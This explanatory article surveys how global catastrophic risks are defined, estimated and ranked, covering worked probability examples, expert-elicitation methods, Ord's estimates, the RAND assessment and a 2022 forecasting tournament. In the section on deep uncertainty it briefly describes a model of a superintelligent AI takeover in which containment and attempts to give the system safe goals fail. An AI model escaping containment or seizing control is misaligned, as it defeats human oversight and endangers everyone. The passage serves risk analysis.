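# How catastrophic risks are ranked for priority-setting: scenarios, expert estimates and long-horizon planning

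## What it means to rank catastrophic risks

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do serious harm to human civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, abrupt climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). No government or charity can spend without limit on all of them, so funders rank them, either explicitly or through their budgets. They have very little experience to go on, because there is no record of large nuclear wars or engineered pandemics comparable to the records insurers use to price house fires.

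### Definitions in law and in philosophy

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on these risks every ten years. Under the Act's definitions, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a global catastrophic risk is a risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", while an existential risk is specifically the potential for human extinction. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war and "emerging technologies", but it doesn't name AI. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND wrote the first assessment under the Act, which treats AI as one of six separate hazards.

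Philosophers mostly define existential risk to include more than extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom applied the term to outcomes that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples of the second kind of outcome, in which humanity need not go extinct: a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and a change in climate that permanently and greatly reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

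Greaves also finds extinction hard to define. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Homo sapiens would also be gone if our descendants evolved into a different species with the same capacity for thought and feeling, but perhaps nothing of value would have been lost. She favours defining an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that destroys about as much expected value as premature extinction would. Expected value here means the value of each possible future weighted by its probability.

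These differences in definition can change the estimates. A person who thinks permanent dictatorship quite likely and extinction very unlikely would report a high existential risk on Bostrom's definition and a low one on the Act's.

### The level of a risk and its priority

The level of a risk is how likely and how bad the catastrophe is, while its priority is how much of the next unit of money or effort should go to it. Priority also depends on what anyone can do about the risk and how much money or effort that would take, so it is a mistake to confuse the two, as people often do. As Baum and Barrett (2018) write in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, "Large risks do not necessarily offer better risk reduction opportunities."

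*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) uses a small worked model to compare two kinds of object that might hit the Earth, though Barrett warns that its inputs are notional. Bright asteroids are easy to see, and astronomers have already found most of the large ones and judged them harmless for the coming century. Dark comets reflect so little light that telescopes may miss them until they are approaching the Earth. On Barrett's inputs, the comets pose about 13 times the risk of the undiscovered asteroids, around 8 in a million a year compared with 0.6 in a million a year.

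He then considers two measures. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over thirty years and would do nothing about dark comets. Storing a year's food for everyone alive would cost $1.8 trillion and would help people survive the aftermath of either kind of impact. He assumes that each measure removes between 10% and 90% of any risk it addresses. On that assumption, tracking removes about twenty times as much risk per dollar as storing food, so the money should go to asteroids even though dark comets are the larger risk.

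Stored food would also help after a nuclear war, since smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Barrett puts the yearly probability of a catastrophic nuclear war between zero and 0.1%, most likely 0.01%, which is far above the probability of either kind of impact. Once he counts this benefit, food stockpiling is about two and a half times as cost-effective as tracking, even though the risk from asteroids and comets is the same. An American Economic Association summary of work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck reports a similar conclusion, that policymakers should weigh all potential catastrophes together, whereas conventional cost-benefit studies typically consider them one at a time.

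A practical limitation of the model is that Barrett's figures are averages over a whole programme, while a funder with a few million dollars needs to know what the next few million would achieve. The first tonnes of grain, in the countries with the smallest reserves, might do far more per dollar than the last.

### Choices that shape the order before anyone estimates anything

Baum and Barrett collect some published thresholds for how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophic risk. One author set the threshold at the death of a quarter of the world's population, which today means about 2 billion people. Others set it somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths. The highest threshold is 200,000 times the lowest, and Baum and Barrett consider all of them arbitrary.

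Whether climate change counts as a catastrophic risk may depend on the death threshold. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a passage of the RAND assessment that uses the one-quarter threshold and reports that no published study suggests climate change would cause a single mass-mortality event of that size. Even a century of cumulative deaths from climate change would fall short. But the same passage puts the one-quarter threshold at about ten times the mortality of the 1918 influenza pandemic, so that pandemic would fall short too. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, the pandemic would easily qualify, and a century of climate change might.

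At the other end, some people would count only extinction, or close to it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between the first catastrophe and none. On that view, most nuclear wars rank much lower. Baum and Barrett reply that Parfit's argument depends on the surviving 1% rebuilding fairly quickly. If they never do, the long-run loss could be comparable to that from extinction. This seems right to the extent that recovery is in doubt, and almost nobody has studied recovery. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on an unsettled factual question about what survivors could do.

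The planning horizon, the span of years that a ranking or plan covers, also moves things around. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, and that what happens in one year has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is therefore

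1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly probability | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

So a risk of 1% a year, which sounds tolerable, makes a catastrophe within a century more likely than not. Multiplying 1% by 100 years would give 100%, which is wrong because it counts centuries with several catastrophes more than once. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 9.5% over a century. Barrett combines different hazards within one period in the same way, by multiplying together the chances of escaping each and subtracting the product from one.

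The first two horizons in the table come from the U.S. Code, which requires each report to include expert estimates of cumulative risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly within the next 10. Writers on existential risk more often use a century. Baum and Barrett draw curves that extend about a billion years, to when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

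A longer horizon can change the order of risks only when their yearly probabilities change over time. If those probabilities were constant, it would raise all the totals but keep their order. Suppose one hazard has a probability of 0.5% every year, and a second comes from a technology that nobody will have for twenty years and has a probability of 1% a year after that. Over 30 years the first is the larger risk, at 14% against 10%. Over a century the second is larger, at 55% against 39%. A constant yearly probability is a fair approximation for supervolcanoes but a poor one for anything that depends on future engineering. For the same reason, converting a 10% risk over a century into about 0.1% a year assumes that the danger is spread evenly, which is very likely false for a new technology.

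A pandemic that AI made possible would fit more than one category of risk. Suppose that someone who could not have built a dangerous pathogen alone builds one with an AI system's help, and it spreads worldwide. This event belongs to both severe pandemics and emerging technologies, which Congress listed as separate examples. Pielke's list of the assessment's six hazards has the same overlap, with AI as one item and pandemics, including those from synthetic biology, as another.

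The category given to a mixed case can change which risk ranks first. Suppose that over some period there is a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic in which AI plays no part, a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe that involves no pathogen, and a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic that AI made possible, and that at most one of these will happen. Counting the mixed case as a pandemic puts pandemics ahead by 4% to 3%, while counting it as an AI catastrophe puts AI ahead by 5% to 2%. If it is counted under both, the two entries add up to 9%, although the true total is 7%. Barrett's formula for combining hazards won't correct that total, because it assumes that the hazards are causally independent, and in the mixed case AI is a cause of the pandemic.

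Nathaniel Cooke, in an essay on what other fields know about risk, describes an even messier case. Climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation drive terrorists to release engineered pathogens at airports around the world, and humanity dies out largely because governments respond badly. That extinction could be attributed to synthetic biology, but Cooke reports that many researchers would rather ask how much each factor contributes to the overall risk. That question is more useful for setting priorities, since vaccines and safeguards on AI systems might each have averted the disaster. But when several causes are all necessary, removing any one of them prevents the event, so each can be assigned all of the risk, and the contributions can add up to more than the total. Anyone comparing a published figure for AI with one for pandemics first has to find out how the estimators counted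 mixed cases, which they often haven't stated.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

People who rank catastrophic risks face several kinds of uncertainty, which call for different responses. One kind is chance. Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, even though the odds are known. The timing of a rare natural disaster is similar if its average frequency is well established. Planners can use the probability of such an event directly in their calculations.

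Other uncertainty comes from ignorance that evidence could remove. Barrett, for example, let the frequency of dark comets range from zero to four times the rate he assumed for bright objects, because published work did not rule out either end. Infrared telescope surveys could narrow that range, and he notes that such surveys have often led astronomers to revise their estimates downwards. Here it may be better to fund research before protection. The line between chance and ignorance can also move. The next asteroid impact seemed a matter of pure chance until astronomers worked out the orbits.

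Deep uncertainty exists when the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The standard example is a takeover by an AI system far more intelligent than any human. Baum and Barrett describe a model that breaks such a takeover into conditions: the system is physically possible, someone builds its precursor, containment fails, attempts to give it safe goals fail, and nothing deters it. The breakdown makes the assumptions visible, but they concede that the numbers put into it will often be very uncertain. Disagreement about value can be just as deep, and evidence about the hazards will not settle it. Greaves points out that premature extinction is enormously bad if the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but that this is less clear on views on which only effects on particular people matter, or which give strong priority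 to reducing suffering.

People disagree about whether deep uncertainty rules out using probabilities. One argument for using them is that one can always ask a person for a betting rate, and anyone who divides a budget between two risks acts as if they had some odds in mind. Cooke, however, reports a general trend among risk scholars to treat some uncertainty as so extreme that nobody can usefully quantify it. Congress asked for separate estimates of likelihood and consequences for individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

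### Where the methods came from

Expert estimation addresses the most direct question, which is how likely a catastrophe is by a given date. Its best-known early technique is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the late 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then answer again, usually over several rounds, so that nobody can dominate through seniority or by talking the most. More recent studies have added superforecasters, generalists with a tested record of accurate short-range forecasts. Most published probabilities of catastrophe come from judgements, many of them far less structured than Delphi.

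Cause ranking is a way for donors to decide where extra resources would do the most good. It grew out of charity evaluation in the late 2000s, when evaluators such as GiveWell began to compare charities by what a donation would achieve. People in the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most beneficial uses of their money and careers, extended the comparison from charities to whole problems. They usually judge a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Because this ranks problems by priority rather than level, it avoids the mistake of sending all the money to the biggest danger. But it ranks individual problems, so it is hard to apply to Barrett's stockpile, where most of the food's value comes from helping with several problems at once.

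Scenario-based and long-horizon planning is used to find plans that would work across very different futures, without requiring a single set of odds. A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, written to test plans rather than to serve as a forecast. This practice also began at RAND in the same decades, when Herman Kahn and others described possible courses of a nuclear war. The oil company Shell adopted it around 1970, and its planners became famous for presenting managers with the possibility of a sharp rise in the oil price before the 1973 shock. Since the 1990s, RAND researchers have used computers to test candidate plans against large numbers of possible futures, a method called robust decision making. Robert Lempert, who helped develop the method, also co-wrote the 2024 assessment for Congress.

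## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened must rely on indirect evidence or judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compared ten methods that researchers had used or could use. The claims covered extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly associated with these.

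Each method was rated, by informal judgement, on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the little evidence there is. Handling of uncertainty is whether estimators can express how unsure they are and whether the method helps them notice their own biases. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could apply the method. Utility is how far the results help set policy and persuade the people who have to act on them.

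| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
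| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known analytical argument, the doomsday argument, uses almost no evidence about hazards. If the present is a random moment in the lifetime of our species, there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last 2.5% of that lifetime. Otherwise, at least 2.5% is still to come, which for a species 200,000 years old means at least 200,000 × 2.5/97.5, or about 5,100 more years. Richard Gott published that figure in 1993. Another version of the argument gives a 20% chance that humanity won't survive the next century, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

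Extrapolation from past events is sounder, but a short record can mislead. Suppose asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. There is then about a two-in-three chance that a century of records would contain no strike, and an analyst who counted only strikes would put the risk at zero. Counting near misses as well would give a better estimate.

In the review, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model or data. A few hours of training can teach most people to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true. Few of the estimators in these sources reported having had such training.

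### Probability and severity

Beard and colleagues set out to study likelihood alone. Seth Baum replied, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), that it cannot be separated from severity. An existential catastrophe is by definition an event above some level of severity, so for any one hazard its probability is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity above the threshold, given the event).

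Willis and colleagues put the probability of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.7% over a century. If one such eruption in a hundred would end civilisation, the probability of that catastrophe is 0.007% a century. If half would, it is about 0.33%. Geologists can estimate the probability of an eruption from old deposits, but the probability that it would end civilisation depends on harvests, trade and government in the years afterwards.

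Baum also pointed out that the methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility tend to be hard to use. He questioned whether the effort is always worthwhile, since an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking however large the risk is. This is true, but it doesn't help much with a fixed budget, where spending on one risk leaves less for the others.

In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off but argued that researchers could easily improve on both sides of it. Their original review had already given the examples of stating one's uncertainty and writing down one's reasoning. Both take very little effort, but many estimators did neither, mainly because they feared looking less credible. Beard and colleagues added that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be partly value judgements. If so, data alone cannot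 determine the second factor in Baum's product.

### What survival so far rules out

We have more evidence about natural hazards than about other catastrophic risks because our ancestors lived with them for a very long time. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humanity has survived to set an upper bound on the total extinction risk from natural causes, including undiscovered ones.

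They assume a constant yearly extinction rate, *μ*. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then *e*^(−*μt*), which for small rates is practically the same as (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year and a species 200,000 years old, this gives

*e*^(−200,000/87,000) = *e*^(−2.3) ≈ 0.10.

So if the natural risk were that high, humanity would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting until now. With a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year the chance would have been about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is likely to be below the first figure and almost certain to be below the second. The bounds become tighter if the record starts earlier:

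| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate that leaves a 10% chance of survival | Rate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern human fossil, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

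The 10% is the probability that we would have survived if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the probability that the rate is that high. To work out the second probability, you also need a prior, meaning a view of how plausible each rate was before you looked at the record. Someone who started out thinking that high rates were much more plausible than low ones would be less reassured by the record.

One objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can study its own survival, so if observers can arise only after a long period of survival, a long record might carry no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could make observations. If that step can happen at any time with a constant probability, the bias is small and always raises the bounds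 by less than a factor of two. For example, if extinction typically came within 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the few populations that reached the step would have done so unusually fast, and they would look back on a record of about 1,000 years rather than 200,000.

The bias is severe only if observers need a fixed, long time to develop. If they always took 200,000 years, every species able to estimate its extinction risk would have survived that long, however high the risk. The paper argues that this is implausible, because observers developing early would have to be even less likely than a species surviving against odds of hundreds of millions to one. It also notes that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing of such developments varied a lot.

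The fossil record of other species provides a separate check, because their survival has little to do with whether humans are here to study it. The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well within the bounds derived from 200,000 years of human survival. Frequent large volcanic eruptions are compatible with those bounds because most are evidently survivable. One recent study estimates that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur once every 17,000 years, which would mean that our ancestors lived through about a dozen of them since the first modern humans.

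The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports Baum's caution that the bounds ignore how an old hazard might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have to multiply the natural risk by at least 14, and by 870 on the tightest bound.

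They also argue, on much weaker evidence, that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. This calculation makes their conclusion plausible but does not measure the risk, because it multiplies Kennedy's informal estimate by an assumed 0.1% and uses the most dangerous year of the Cold War.

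### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

If an event has no precedent, it may still consist of steps that do. An analyst can estimate each step and multiply:

P(all steps) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given both), and so on.

The probability that two safeguards both fail depends heavily on whether their failures are linked. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards, each of which fails in 10% of accidents. If they fail independently, both fail in 1% of accidents. If the same tired technician operates both, the second might fail in half of the accidents in which the first does, and both would then fail in 5% of accidents. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or". A Bayesian network extends the fault tree by attaching a table of conditional probabilities to each step,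 so it better represents failures that share a cause.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used three approaches to estimate the yearly probability that engineered or weaponised disease would cause an existential catastrophe. They loosely define such a catastrophe as human extinction, although one of their models also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation.

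The first estimate came from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, who gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Spread evenly over 92 years, that is about 1 in 4,600 a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the survey answers as probably very subjective and unreliable.

Their second approach concerns research that makes pathogens more dangerous. It has five steps:

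1. An earlier risk assessment put the yearly probability that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%.
2. That assessment judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, which doubles the figure.
3. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which multiplies it by four.
4. The yearly probability of a pandemic is therefore 0.016% to 0.8%.
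5. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, which leaves between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million a year.

They call the 1 in 10,000 figure somewhat arbitrary. The result is proportional to it, so using 1 in 100 instead would make the result a hundred times larger.

The third approach extrapolates from smaller attacks. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which the probability that an event kills more than *x* people falls in proportion to *x* raised to a negative power. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons the exponent is about −0.5, so an attack that kills 1,000 people is about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person. Carried on to 5 billion deaths, this gives

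(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014.

With one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the risk is 1.4 in a million a year. For war, the exponent is −0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would be that deadly. Assuming a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would cause such a death toll, and again a 10% chance of extinction, the risk is 5 in 10 million a year.

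| Approach | Yearly probability | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 4,600 | about 2% |
| Dangerous research | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Terrorism, power law | 1 in 700,000 | 0.014% |
| War, power law | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% |

The highest of these is almost 14,000 times the lowest. Even the power law is less objective than it looks, because it is extrapolated so far beyond the data. If the exponent for terrorism were −0.6, an attack with 5 billion deaths would be about nine times less likely. Beard and colleagues describe a still larger gap between two teams who used the same simple model of laboratory escapes but chose different inputs. Their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

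The estimates vary too widely to show whether a biological catastrophe is more likely than a large asteroid impact. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. A biological catastrophe is about a tenth as likely as such an impact on the lowest research estimate, but over a thousand times more likely on the survey estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer their results only as rough orders of magnitude. They also consider the models based on data conservative, because historical records can't reflect future technology that might give many more people access to advanced bioweapons.

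### Allowing for a flawed model

A calculation that yields one in 60 million is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the correction for this in 2010, with particle colliders as their main example. The probability of a catastrophe has two parts, one for the case where the argument is sound and one for the case where it is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

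Take the lowest research estimate, 1.6 in 100 million a year. Suppose that there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that in that case the survey's 1 in 4,600 (2.2 in 10,000) is about right. Then

P(X) = 0.000000016 × 0.99 + 0.00022 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000022.

The resulting probability is about 1 in 450,000, nearly 140 times the model's own estimate, even though we trusted the model 99%. With 99.99% trust, it would still be more than double the model's estimate. Very small probabilities mostly reflect confidence in the argument behind them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the related point that uncertainty about a very low estimate is no cause for reassurance.

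ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that published probabilities of disaster at one American collider ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Suppose the argument for the lower figure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. Then 1 in 50 million could be roughly right overall only if the probability of disaster, given that mistake, were still below about 1 in 50,000. Physicists can defend that limit separately, because cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies without destroying anything. Adding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses is often more useful than refining the first.

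The correction can also lower an estimate. If a model gives 10%, but there is an even chance that the model is flawed and the true figure is 1%, the result is 5.5%. P(X | flawed) is difficult to estimate because by assumption there is no good model to supply it, so someone has to judge it.

### Asking experts and combining their answers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from people and combining them. How the judgements are combined can matter more than which experts are chosen. If five experts put the probability of some catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the mean is about 12.6% and the median is 2%.

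The mean is their sum divided by five, 12.6%. The median, the middle answer, is 2%. The third common method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which here are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. The geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root of their product, about 0.0297, which converts back to a probability of 2.9%. The three rules also respond differently when one expert takes a more extreme view:

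| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls to 0.001% | Highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 1.2% | 4.4% |

The mean is suitable when one of the five experts has the right number but nobody knows which. It uses the same arithmetic as the correction for a flawed model, and one alarmed expert can dominate it. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. If all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, their combined odds also double. The mean would rise from 12.6% to about 18%, whereas doubling its odds would give about 22%. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

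One extreme answer usually has little effect on the median, which is probably why most surveys use it. But the median doesn't reflect how far above it the high answers are, and those may matter most to someone deciding on precautions. Also, when a question has several parts, multiplying the median answers can give a different result from the median of the experts' overall probabilities. Suppose three experts put the probability of superintelligent AI at 80%, 50% and 10%, and the probability that it would cause extinction if built at 5%, 60% and 20%, in the same order. The medians are 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%. The experts' overall probabilities are 4%, 30% and 2%, with a median of 4%. Readers need to know which of these figures a survey reports.

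These rules combine the individual answers but do not improve them. In a Delphi exercise, the five participants would see an anonymous summary between rounds, and those who said 0.1% and 50% would have to give their reasons. Suppose the second-round estimates are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. The mean falls to 5.7% and the geometric mean of odds to 2.6%, while the median stays at 2%. The three results are now closer together, but the outliers may have moved because they heard good arguments or because they disliked being outliers. The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) drops the aim of consensus. Participants argue directly with one another, then give their final estimates privately.

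Another option, the risk analyst Roger Cooke's "classical" method, gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions whose answers are known or easy to find out. If the expert who said 1% earned half the weight and the other four shared the rest equally, the weighted mean would be 8.3%. Multiple studies have found that Cooke's method beats simple averaging. Beard and colleagues rate it poorly here because nobody can set test questions about human extinction, and experts who do well on short-range questions may not do well on forecasts spanning a century.

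Expert estimates also depend on how the interviewer asks. In 2018 David Manheim asked infectious disease experts how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. They were unused to thinking in probabilities and tended to reject the idea outright. He pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them describe what properties it would need. All but one then accepted that it was possible, and their judgements agreed reasonably well. The exception trusted public health agencies to stop any such outbreak. None wanted to be quoted, because they thought even discussing the subject could damage their reputations. On a questionnaire they would probably all have answered zero, though Manheim may also have talked some of them into a higher number.

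### Ord's estimates and the RAND assessment

The best-known set of estimates comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord, a philosopher and co-author of the survival study, put the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. His definition, like Bostrom's, covers more than extinction. Four years later, Willis and colleagues assessed much the same hazards for the US government. They mostly reported how likely the triggering event is, and gave no figure where they thought the evidence was too poor.

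| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Likelihood in the assessment by Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | Deeply uncertain, no figure |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Little evidence, no figure |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Increasing, no figure |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Estimates of a war this century range from negligible to over 80% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C |
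| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | One supereruption in about 15,000 years |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | One 3-kilometre object in about 10 million years |

Baum's product shows that the two columns are compatible. A supereruption has about a 0.7% chance of happening this century, so Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe from one implies that about 1 in 70 supereruptions would cause such a catastrophe.

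Ord also put the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30. He describes all his figures as personal judgements that aim at the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total is close to the 19% for extinction before 2100 in the 2008 Oxford survey, but both are subjective, so the agreement is weak support. Critics think Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. His 1 in 30 for pandemics is over 200 times the highest estimate for a century that Millett and Snyder-Beattie derived from data. Part of the gap comes from his wider definition, but most of it probably comes from the advances he expects in biotechnology, which their models leave out.

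In a 2024 talk on what had changed since his book, Ord said the outlook for climate change had improved and the danger of nuclear war had grown. By then, climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C.

Willis and colleagues do not centre their assessment on probabilities, for two reasons. First, the evidence on several of the hazards is so sparse that they would have little confidence in any estimate, whatever its source. They specifically doubt that structured elicitation would help with very new or poorly understood risks, and they give AI as an example of an entirely new one. Second, they argue that the six hazards arise from such different processes that putting them on a single scale would hide more than it revealed.

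For every hazard they instead asked the same questions: how the catastrophe could come about, what it would do, how the risk might change within ten years, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. The consequences they considered were deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They reported confidence separately from likelihood, and warned that low confidence in an outcome does not mean it is improbable. For AI, they concluded that the risk appears to be rising but that nobody can say by how much. They listed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions, but none for recovering from one, because the possible outcomes were too unclear.

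Beard and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of elicitation. They recommend it for AI in particular, since unstructured surveys already supply the numbers that people quote. They have a point, because refusing to give a probability doesn't stop others from using worse ones. But a careful procedure cannot create knowledge that the experts lack, and people may trust the result more than they should because the procedure looks careful. Willis and colleagues' approach shows planners where they could intervene in each hazard and which parts of the causal chain nobody understands, but a department with money for only one more programme could not use it to choose between AI and pandemics.

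## How far the estimates can be trusted

Structured elicitation, which Beard and colleagues recommend, has had one large trial on catastrophic risks. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the probability of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. They spent months on questions that most survey respondents answer in minutes. Some of their short-range forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

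### The 2022 tournament

Ordinary forecasting tournaments depend on feedback. Forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right, and the organisers reward the most accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-range events that can stand in for the long-range ones are hard to find.

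The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to these groups' actual forecasts scored best. The hope is that trying to predict what other careful people will conclude makes participants think carefully themselves. The institute also paid prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

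Participants first worked alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. In the fourth stage they read another team's reasons before giving their final answers. A "catastrophe" was an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean about 800 million people. "Extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The median probabilities by 2100 were:

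| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The experts in each row for a single cause are specialists in that subject. The figures for pathogens are less reliable than the rest. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers feared that discussing how pathogens could kill so many people might produce dangerous ideas. They put these questions in separate surveys, where participants didn't debate their answers or give written reasons, and only seven biorisk experts answered the last survey.

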